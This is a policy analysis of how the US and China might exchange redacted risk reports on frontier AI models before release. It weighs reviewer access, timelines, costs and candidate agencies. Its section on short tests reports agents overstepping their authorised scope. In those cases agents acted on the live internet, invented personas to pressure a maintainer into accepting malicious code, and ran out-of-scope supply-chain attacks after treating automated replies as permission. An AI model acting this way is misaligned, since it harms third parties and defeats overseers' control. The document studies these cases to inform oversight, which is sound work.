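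| Part of the report | Full copy for the developer's own government | Redacted copy for the other government |
|---|---|---|
| Release plan | Date, first customers, tools the model can use, hosted or open weights | The same |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Exact scores with and without safeguards, methods, number of attempts, compute budget, transcripts | Scores in broad bands, with methods and budgets but no transcripts |
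| Unpatched software flaws | Affected products, severity and progress of repairs, but no attack code | Number and general type; product names once the maintainers have issued a repair |
| Biology and chemistry | Detailed tasks and results | Overall level of help, without organisms, recipes or laboratory methods |
| Safeguards | Design, settings, failure rates and known ways around them | List of safeguards and failure rates |
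| Behaviour outside instructions | Incidents during testing, with transcripts | Summary of each incident and the test conditions |
| Training data | Dangerous topics that the developer included or filtered out | Topics that the developer filtered out |
| Outside tests | Full findings | Findings, with the same cuts as above |
| Limits | What nobody tested, and changes that would make the report out of date | The same |

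Unpatched flaws are the most awkward information to include in a risk report. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, the model found and used two others that nobody had known about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company was still disclosing them to the maintainers. A risk report that described both flaws would have given a foreign government, as well as the American one, a way to break into other people's computers until the flaws were fixed. This will happen often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test in which the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness, and each success in such a test may be a working attack on a product that people use.

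The foreign reader loses less than it might seem when the product's name is withheld, because the maintainers can fix the flaw without help from Beijing or Washington, and the fix protects users in both countries once they install it. The reader mainly needs to know that a model with this ability is coming and roughly how good it is.

The developer would have a strong incentive to redact too much. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a plan for American regulation that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) points out that almost anything could be classed as a trade secret or a security matter. Khan wants a regulator to hold a confidential, unredacted copy and an adjudicator to settle disputes over redactions. In a shared review, the developer's own government would already have the full copy. A reviewer in Beijing who suspected that an American developer's redaction hid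 something dangerous could ask Washington to check it, but she would have to trust a rival government's answer. An American reviewer asking about a Chinese model would face the same problem. If the developer numbered each redaction and gave a reason for it, reviewers would at least know how much was missing.

Rules on how a reader may use the report would help a little. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or safeguards, threats such as theft, and dangerous capabilities. A company may use what it receives only for purposes such as detecting attacks, improving safeguards and designing safety tests. The two governments could copy those terms, so that a receiving body could warn hospitals and power companies but couldn't pass tips to its own developers. It would be very hard to catch a government breaking that promise,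 so most of the protection has to come from what the developer leaves out of the report.

### The report, the model or its inner workings

A reviewer with only the report can judge whether the developer ran sensible tests, gave the model a fair chance to succeed, and drew conclusions that follow from the scores. She can also compare the report with those of other developers, but she can't confirm any of the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Reading a report would be close to the bottom of this scale. It also exposes the least information, giving the reviewer some idea of which kinds of software the model can attack and how often its safeguards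 fail.

In supervised queries, the reviewer would send her own prompts to the model on the developer's servers while the developer's staff watched and kept a log. She could repeat a sample of the reported tests and check whether the safeguards blocked the attacks they were meant to block. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, December 2025) announced that the time the institute's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers still found weaknesses in every system they tested. A skilled reviewer might well find one during the four days of testing, so how long she took would be more useful to know than whether she succeeded.

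Reviewers can measure a model's abilities much better with its safeguards off, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. But Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would be likely to give the other country's reviewers that access to a new model. A reasonable division would keep the safeguards on for the foreign reviewer and let the developer's own government test without them.

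Queries would also reveal sensitive information to both sides. The reviewer could save the model's answers and use them to train another model (distillation), so the developer would want to limit the number of prompts. The developer would see the reviewer's questions, so a government specialist who asked about a particular pathogen would reveal to a foreign company what her government worries about.

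Deeper technical access means looking inside the model or altering it. The reviewer might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, train the model further on her own data, or inspect the internal activity behind an answer. These methods can uncover abilities that a model hides or refuses to use, and can expose "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues say that the word probabilities alone can let an evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design, and that fuller access might let her recover some of its parameters. They know of no case in which outside evaluators have had full access to the insides of a closed model.

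This objection is much weaker for a model that the developer plans to release as open weights. In two weeks anyone will be able to inspect and retrain it, so early access on the developer's servers gives away very little. Deeper access would also do the most good for these models, because people will strip out the safeguards after release. The reviewer could try to remove the safeguards first by retraining the model, and report how many hours that took.

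For other models, one or two weeks leaves little time for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think the fullest access needs more than 20 working days, and that detailed information loses much of its value when evaluators have no time to use it. In two weeks, a foreign reviewer would do best with a good report and a few days of supervised queries.

### What short tests have found

A short test that AISI ran in July 2026 had alarming results. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

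In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, the agents did things on the real internet that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so the nine runs weren't independent.

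These tests took only a few days and exposed a kind of behaviour that AISI had never seen in the real world. Approved American customers were already using Mythos 5. AISI found the deception without looking for it. It read what the agents had been doing only after its security team noticed, on the morning of 28 July, that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A reviewer who checked only whether the models solved the challenge could have missed the deception.

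AISI is cautious about what the runs prove, because some of the prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could only succeed by going beyond the task, and because AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI points out that the prompt did list the networks the agents could attack and name several systems that were off limits. Nobody knows to what extent the agents understood that the people were real. The plainest lesson for a shared review is that testing can itself be dangerous. If an American model attacked a Chinese company during a test for the Chinese government, the review would have caused the sort of incident the two countries set up their channel to handle. Supervised queries should run without access to the open internet, with someone watching.

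AISI then looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its release, using tests run entirely inside a simulation. The tests covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that as a yes, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

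Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and its usual filters were off. Even so, the result is a good argument for outside testing. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true because the tests were different. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's tests would have thought Astra had improved in the same area where AISI found it worse.

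AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout. But the security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's system card already described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities. So OpenAI knew about the problem before release, and careful readers could learn of it at launch. A shared review would have given both governments the same pages on 20 August, two weeks before the rollout. Reviewers can send a developer useful comments long before they have a polished article.

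Computing time is a minor constraint on a short review, provided that the test exists on the day the report arrives. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Based on the median cost, the 12 attempts cost about $2,000 in total. Even the slower GPT-6 Astra could have finished two typical runs back to back between Thursday morning and Sunday night of the 14-day timetable.

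Zero Energy's results need a lot of explanation, though. The safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. If a risk report said only that a model had broken into a hardened network 12 times out of 12, a foreign reader could easily mistake the model for a weapon that worked on any company. AISI published these findings on 1 December. The model had been on sale for two weeks by then, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

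Research suggests that two weeks is short for proper testing. Charnock and colleagues say that with one to three weeks of access, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests and well-known attacks, but they usually have no time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A 14-day window has ten working days, and the timetable above leaves two of them, plus a weekend, for tests. Developers have often given evaluators fewer than 20 working days. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

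A short review can catch a failure that somebody has already seen in another model and built a test for. AISI was able to look for supply-chain attacks in Astra because Mythos 5 had attempted one in July. AISI admits that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved technical problem. A third week of review wouldn't solve it, and the receiving bodies would do better to spend the months between reviews building tests.

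### When reviewers find a problem or run out of time

If the reviewers of the Californian model got the same result as AISI did for Astra, they would tell the company on Monday 8 March that its model carries out unauthorised attacks in 29% of simulated runs. The company might think that new monitoring would stop most of these attacks, but not be able to be sure by 15 March.

If the reviewers can only advise, the company decides. It might release the model on time with the new monitoring, say so in its reply, and accept the blame if the monitoring fails. This is the simplest arrangement and the only one that gives a foreign government no power over an American product. OpenAI's June plan for American law works similarly. CAISI, the US testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release but couldn't block them, and the developer would publish the findings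 and its response. Khan argues that this may work for most risks but is weakest for catastrophes. Disclosing the evaluator's warning afterwards or suing the developer wouldn't undo a biological attack.

Khan's sharper criticism is of the deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI hasn't finished in time because it lacks staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. The rule would therefore be weakest when the evaluator had too much work. This could happen even if developers didn't plan it. If three of them finished models in the same week, at least one model would be released only partly examined. A shared review would have this weakness in both countries, since either receiving body could fall behind.

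Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic permission. In the example, the reviewers might get one more week, until 22 March, to test the new monitoring. The decision would still belong to the company afterwards. But if extensions were easy to get, an overloaded body would ask for one every time, and the two-week window would become three weeks. A foreign body might also use them to slow down a competitor. To limit this abuse, each model could have only one extension, and the reviewers would have to justify it with a specific test result or unanswered question rather than a general backlog.

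A veto would let the reviewers hold the model back until the company satisfied them, which offers the most protection if their concerns are justified. Khan notes that Anthropic's own proposal in June took this approach, with testing modelled on aviation and a government power to block or reverse a deployment. Within one country, courts and elections put some limits on such a power, but they would not limit a rival government, which could block a model simply because it was good. A Chinese veto would also turn the review into the licensing system that its American critics already fear, and put Beijing in control of it.

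The best compromise is probably to let both bodies comment but allow only the one in the developer's country to grant the extra week. A Chinese reviewer worried about an American model would have to persuade American officials that her question deserved an answer, and American reviewers would be in the same position with a Chinese model. This makes the foreign body weaker, but a company is much more likely to send its report to a reader who can't delay the release. For open weights, there is a case for making the extension automatic whenever either body reports a serious unanswered question, since released weights can't be recalled.

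### What the wait would cost

The costs depend on how long the window is, how often developers release models, and whether rivals also wait. The table shows rough figures for a one-week window, a two-week window, and a two-week window in which every review gets the extra week.

| | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a seven-week lead | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| Revenue lost per release | $0.12 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.37 billion |
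| Review-weeks a year at each receiving body | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Share of days with three or more reviews open | 2% | 13% | 28% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the median model to take the lead kept it for about seven weeks. The first row uses this estimate, which makes a two-week delay about 29% of the lead. The calculation assumes that the next leading model's release date is fixed. If that model is also delayed by two weeks, the first model's lead starts later but lasts just as long.

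A two-week wait could cost a large developer about $0.25 billion in revenue per release. This estimate is for a company that earns $65 billion a year, the annual rate reported for Anthropic in the summer of 2026. It assumes that a new model adds 10% to revenue, or $6.5 billion a year, from its first day, and that the company never recovers the sales it misses while waiting. Four such releases a year would cost about $1 billion, or 1.5% of revenue, which is a lot of money but bearable for a company of this size. The loss would be larger if customers went to a rival during the wait and stayed there. An American developer would lose nothing if it fitted the review inside the 30 days of early access it was already giving its own government.

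The workload may be a bigger obstacle than the money. If eight developers each released four models a year, each receiving body would get 32 reports. At two weeks per report, that is 64 weeks of work for one team, so each body would need at least two teams. Even two teams would sometimes fall behind. If the releases were spread at random through the year, three or more reviews would be open at once on about 13% of days. The overlap would probably be worse in practice, because developers sometimes time their releases to answer a competitor. Giving every reviewer the European code's 20 working days would double each body's workload to 128 weeks.

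Exempting minor updates from review could save as much work as halving the review window. If half of the 32 releases were minor updates, 14-day reviews of the rest would take 32 review-weeks a year, the same as seven-day reviews of every release. The longer window would also give reviewers time to run some tests.

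## Who would receive the risk reports in each country?

The review teams in each country would need an institution to work for. That institution would need reviewers with the technical skill to tell a fair test from a weak one. It would need buildings, computers and staff that can keep descriptions of unpatched software flaws from thieves, and rules that keep those descriptions from the government's own hackers. It would need legal authority to collect reports and, if the wait is compulsory, to make developers hold a model back. It would also need quick access to senior decision-makers, because a warning is useless if they read it only after the model is released.

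No institution in either country meets all four requirements. The United States has a capable testing centre with no power and little money, while China has a powerful regulator that mainly oversees online content.

### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI is the natural American candidate because it already tests unreleased models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

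All five agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't stop a release. It wouldn't need that power for a review that only produces comments, but it also couldn't make a developer submit a report or wait two weeks after submitting it.

Money is a more immediate problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin give $15 million in a commentary for the Slovenian newspaper Delo. If eight developers sent in a total of 32 reports a year and CAISI spent its whole budget on them, it would have between $310,000 and $470,000 per report. Computing for a test like Zero Energy costs a few thousand dollars, so most of the money would go to staff, whom the companies under review can usually pay more.

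CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days after he started, because he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman took over as acting director while still running the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations too. The Asia Society cites a report that officials told CAISI in June to pause publication while they carried out a new executive order.

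The White House has since drawn CAISI closer. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By November, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. It had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some critics fear that political staff will now soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen. Access to the White House would be valuable for a shared review, but a Chinese developer would have good reason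 to ask whether comments from such an office were about safety or trade.

CAISI's mandate would also worry that developer. When the Commerce Department created CAISI out of the former AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it told the centre to evaluate the AI systems of "adversaries", and CAISI has tested Chinese models. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI must also guard American technologies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. It might therefore have to object to China's review window while running the matching one in the United States.

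### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order behind the 30-day offer, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a way of testing models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only had to be consulted.

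The process begins with a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The agencies set a threshold on these tests, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. R&D World (2026) reported that the period had been reduced from 90 days.

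The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so they can end long before the public launch. If the order had been in force in March, Anthropic could have shown Mythos to the government before sending it to anyone in Project Glasswing. A shared review should start at the same point.

The order is otherwise a poor basis for a shared review. It covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at breaking into networks but very good at designing a biological virus wouldn't qualify. The threshold is secret, and developers have to ask whether a model has crossed it. American officials could explain CAISI's unclassified tests to their Chinese counterparts, but they couldn't describe this benchmark without declassifying some of it. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected may therefore have to leave out the most important American test.

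The order also does not let the agencies make a developer wait before releasing a model. It explicitly rules out using the section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a compulsory waiting period would need another legal basis, most likely an act of Congress. The agencies' access is also subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so an American agency that learned something alarming about a model might need the developer's permission before telling the Chinese government.

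The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen them. The framework was still secret on 10 September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive", but outsiders can't tell how long the agencies had the model or what they told the company.

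Some secrecy about test questions is sensible, since a developer could train a model to pass or fail them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because a Chinese official deciding whether to match an American review window would need to know at least which models it covered and how long it lasted. Lee and Hedlin want the White House to publish the framework and make it binding, or else work with Congress on a law. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government.

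### The other American candidates

The NSA has some of the government's best hacking specialists and long experience of keeping secrets. Its AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The order also gives the NSA authority over which models are covered. But the agency breaks into foreign computers, and its director commands the military's cyber forces, so a Chinese developer would not willingly send it an account of what a new model can attack. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should test even American models. The Asia Society's analysts doubt that the NSA should take part in the early rounds of US–China talks.

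Cairncross's office led much of the drafting of the June order and has direct access to the White House. But it has only a few dozen staff, some of its AI specialists have left, and its job is to coordinate other agencies. It could press another department for a late reply, but it couldn't read 32 technical reports a year. CISA has more people, but it has lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June.

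The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories would be well suited to read part of an American report. Since April 2024, they and the National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret environment. In mid-2026, the Asia Society described these tests as the government's only continuing classified evaluations of frontier models. The tests led to filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning about the filters through the Frontier Model Forum. The laboratories also have experts in chemical and biological weapons. However, the June order gives the laboratories no role. Three of them also design nuclear weapons, so they couldn't plausibly receive reports from China.

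Treasury has authority because Bessent is close to the president, but it has only a small staff for this work. The order gives Treasury a role in setting up a clearinghouse that checks newly discovered software flaws and coordinates repairs. An American developer could send details of unpatched flaws to the clearinghouse and leave them out of the copy of the risk report that goes to ordinary reviewers.

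The "Super Intelligence Force" has the best access to decision-makers. Trump announced it on 4 October with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration doesn't present it as a conventional regulator. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks of AI and the government's role. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its charter reportedly raises the possibility of a legal duty for labs to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. It would be natural to consider a duty to submit risk reports at the same time. But the task force is a committee of busy senior people with no known testing staff, so it could tell CAISI to run a shared review. It would be a bad place for Chinese companies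 to send documents, because the head of American intelligence chairs it.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brings in a different group of readers. Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes a promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

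CNA (2026) reported that at the 3 December meeting, which set the year-end deadline for auditors, the companies also said they would aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance.

These auditors may end up knowing more about American models than anyone in government, but they answer to the companies. The accord doesn't provide for a government-chosen auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Lee and Hedlin point out that it sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't require companies to notify regulators. They want an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors, which would make unwelcome findings easier to believe. Even then, an auditor couldn't replace a body that receives the risk reports, though the auditor's findings would be very useful in the part of the report that covers outside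 tests.

The accord and CAISI's agreements also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't among the five developers that have agreements with CAISI. A receiving body that relied on only one of these lists would miss at least one large American company.

### China's filing rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has much stronger powers over release than CAISI. Its rules apply when a company plans to offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Before the company in Hangzhou could launch a public chatbot using its new model, for example, it would have to complete a security assessment and file with the CAC. Officials can inspect the training data, the algorithms and the annotation (the labels and ratings people have added to the data). The CAC works with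 technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre. After launch, the company has to control harmful content, protect users and label material made by AI.

The Asia Society's analysts call this system China's main clearance mechanism for generative AI services. The CAC could require companies to include a risk report with the documents they already submit, and tell them not to launch until the two weeks are over.

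But the rules depend on how a company uses a model, so a dangerous model may never trigger them. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. The Hangzhou company might therefore have to file before opening a chatbot, but perhaps not before putting the same model online for anyone to download. A shared review would need to give priority to the release of weights. China would probably have to amend its rules, or at least say officially that publishing weights counts as providing a service to the public.

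The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is much closer to the subject of a risk report, but it is only guidance, so a company that ignored it wouldn't in itself be breaking a binding rule. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued it in 2026. The September 2025 version covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Version 3.0 also names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao adds that the framework gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access during training.

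The framework would still give a Chinese reviewer an official list of dangers to look for, and she could ask an American developer about self-improvement without inventing a new category. The binding filing rules and the voluntary framework would work better together. The CAC could keep its power to collect documents and add some of the framework's tests to the filings it requires.

The main doubt about the CAC is its expertise. It specialises in online information, public opinion and data security, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. On 1 September 2026 it called for vigilance over frontier models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, but issuing that warning takes far less expertise than judging whether a particular sandbox would hold. The CAC has excellent access to China's leadership,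 because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior position on the party commission above it.

### Ministries, security services and laboratories

The industry ministry sets technical standards and has links to several research bodies that understand testing. The science ministry funds research, and one of its vice ministers has represented China at international meetings on AI safety. Either could help choose specialists, but neither has the CAC's control over the launch of public AI services. The foreign ministry is good at talking to other countries but depends on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua University, for technical advice. It also lacks the rank and budget to direct the relevant agencies, so it would have to pass any risk report it received to another body.

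The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, is more influential. It oversees much of the planning for data centres and AI investment, and it has gained power in cases where AI companies want to restructure abroad. It isn't mainly a technical agency, and the Asia Society's analysts say it focuses more on building up the industry than on the safety of frontier models. It would be a useful ally for a receiving body, since it could tell a large company that the review was a national priority. But it would have a conflict of interest if it read the reports itself, because an American report might help it decide where Chinese companies should invest.

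China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security have strong hacking expertise. The public security ministry also enforces rules on how companies protect their networks. As with the NSA, the people best able to judge an American model's attacks would also be tempted to use them. Washington would probably refuse any arrangement that named either ministry as a reader, but it would be much harder to ensure that neither ever saw a report sent to another Chinese agency.

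CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions, which launched it in February 2025. Its name and its role at international events make it look like CAISI's counterpart, but it doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. Among them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a strong candidate to receive the reports. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety and has close ties to researchers abroad. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has capable people, but it is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, is another possibility.

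None of these laboratories can order a company to hand over a model. The Asia Society's analysts also see no sign that the laboratories have built arrangements for classified testing like those in the United States. They could competently read a redacted American report, but a Chinese developer might decline to send them its own.

Lee and Hedlin write that the Chinese government has sent representatives of the CAC and the NDRC to Chinese labs to discuss possibly limiting the release of the most advanced models. This is weak evidence of a new policy, because the claim is a single sentence in an opinion piece and they don't name the labs or describe any result. The claim does fit MacCarthy's view that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. If it is right, the CAC and the NDRC would be the obvious agencies to approve a review window.

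Lee and Hedlin report a more detailed idea from outside the government. The developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is preparing a framework with Concordia AI that sorts open models into three zones. Developers could publish green models in full, would release yellow models in stages with controlled access for vetted researchers, and would withhold red models until a review was complete. For the most dangerous Chinese models, the red zone would serve the same purpose as the review window, but the wait would depend on the findings instead of a fixed date.

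### The gap between expertise and authority

The Asia Society's analysts argue that, in both countries, the people who know how to evaluate frontier models are not the officials with the power to act on the findings. They think this is a serious obstacle to US–China talks. The table gives rough ratings for the main candidates.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Secure handling | Legal authority | Access to decision-makers |
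|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| CAISI | Strong, but short of staff and money | Fair; its own tests are unclassified | None over release | Growing |
| NSA | Strong on hacking | Strong against thieves, but it has its own hackers | Decides which models are covered | Strong |
| National Cyber Director | Limited | Strong | Coordinates others | Strong |
| Energy Department laboratories | Strong on weapons | Strong | None | Limited |
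| Treasury | Weak | Fair | Shares control of the framework | Strong |
| Super Intelligence Force | No known testers | Strong | Advises only | Strongest |
| **China** | | | | |
| CAC | Mainly content and data | Unclear | Strong over public services, unclear over open weights | Strong |
| NDRC | Weak on safety | Unclear | Strong over investment | Strong |
| Industry and science ministries | Fair, through linked institutes | Unclear | Limited over release | Fair |
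| Foreign ministry | Weak | Fair | None over developers | Limited |
| Security services | Strong on hacking | Strong against thieves, but they have their own hackers | Strong on security | Strong |
| CnAISDA | None of its own | None of its own | None | Through its members |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Strong | Unclear | None | Limited |

Lee and Hedlin describe much the same gap, but Lee works at the Asia Society's policy institute, so their accounts don't really confirm each other independently. The evidence for the gap is still good, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary by design and the Chinese filing rules clearly give power to a regulator that isn't built to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

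The gap matters less for a review that only produces comments than it would for a treaty or a licensing system. Each country needs one authority that can make developers submit a report and wait, and one group of specialists to read it. Nobody in Washington has to decide whether a Chinese model is safe enough to sell. The authority and the specialists could belong to different institutions. In China, the CAC could collect reports and enforce the wait while the Shanghai AI Laboratory read them. In the United States, Congress could require developers to wait while CAISI read the reports.

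For that division to work, the CAC would have to pass on the laboratory's questions quickly and in full, even when they embarrassed a company that the government wanted to succeed. The Asia Society's analysts also warn that an American agency would have trouble working with a Chinese network, because a network can't sign an agreement or answer a call at short notice as an agency can. They hope talks with the United States will push China to concentrate its testing in a few stronger institutions.

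### Four routes for a report

In the opening example, the company sent its report to both countries itself. In practice, governments would probably want more control over what crossed the border. They could exchange the reports directly, keep each report in its home country, let technical institutes exchange them, or give them to a neutral organisation.

If governments exchanged the reports, the Californian company would give its full report to Washington, which would send a redacted copy to Beijing. Officials could remove secrets that the company had missed, and each government could be sure that the other had received an official document. The governments would gain the most from this route, but it would expose the companies to trade disputes. Bessent runs the AI talks through the trade channel, so a negotiator could hold back a report until he got an answer on tariffs. The exchange would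 also be slow, because a question from a Chinese reviewer would pass through two governments before it reached the company. A round that takes one day in the 14-day timetable could easily take three or four.

It would be much easier for each developer to report only to its own government, which could begin without waiting for the other country. Developers would reveal the least information, and a Chinese company wouldn't have to choose between obeying Beijing and satisfying Washington. But people in the other country would be exposed. When Astra found two unknown flaws in Chrome's software, a report made only to Washington could have reached the NSA long before anyone in China could prepare. Chinese security services would have the same advantage with a Chinese model. Governments could reduce the danger by sending each other a short notice with the model's name, its release date and the general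 type of risk, but this would give the other side almost nothing to comment on.

Technical institutes, such as CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, would produce the most useful comments in the time available. Their specialists could ask each other about test conditions without turning every question into a diplomatic message, and the public in both countries would benefit if the specialists found real problems. But the US government would have to assume that the Chinese government could read anything sent to a state-backed laboratory. The exchange would also put staff at risk. Burns lost his job because he had worked for an American AI company, so a CAISI official who regularly exchanged reports with Shanghai would need explicit written permission.

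The two sides would also have to get to know each other. The Asia Society's analysts say that American officials, including those from CAISI, haven't engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers at international meetings. Chinese researchers often argue that proper assessment requires access to the model, which can sound to officials in Washington like a request for American technology. It would help if the two sides agreed from the start that the institutes would exchange only redacted reports and leave supervised queries for later.

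A neutral third party, such as an institute in Singapore or Switzerland, could hold the full reports from both countries and send each side a redacted version. If a reviewer doubted a redaction, the institute could check it, so she wouldn't have to trust a rival government's answer. But holding every major developer's secrets in one place would make the institute an attractive target for spies, which would put both governments at risk. The institute would also have no legal power over any company and would have to recruit specialists. Existing institutions don't fit well either. Britain's AISI has the skills, but Britain is a close American ally, and the world AI cooperation organisation that China has proposed would be based in Shanghai.

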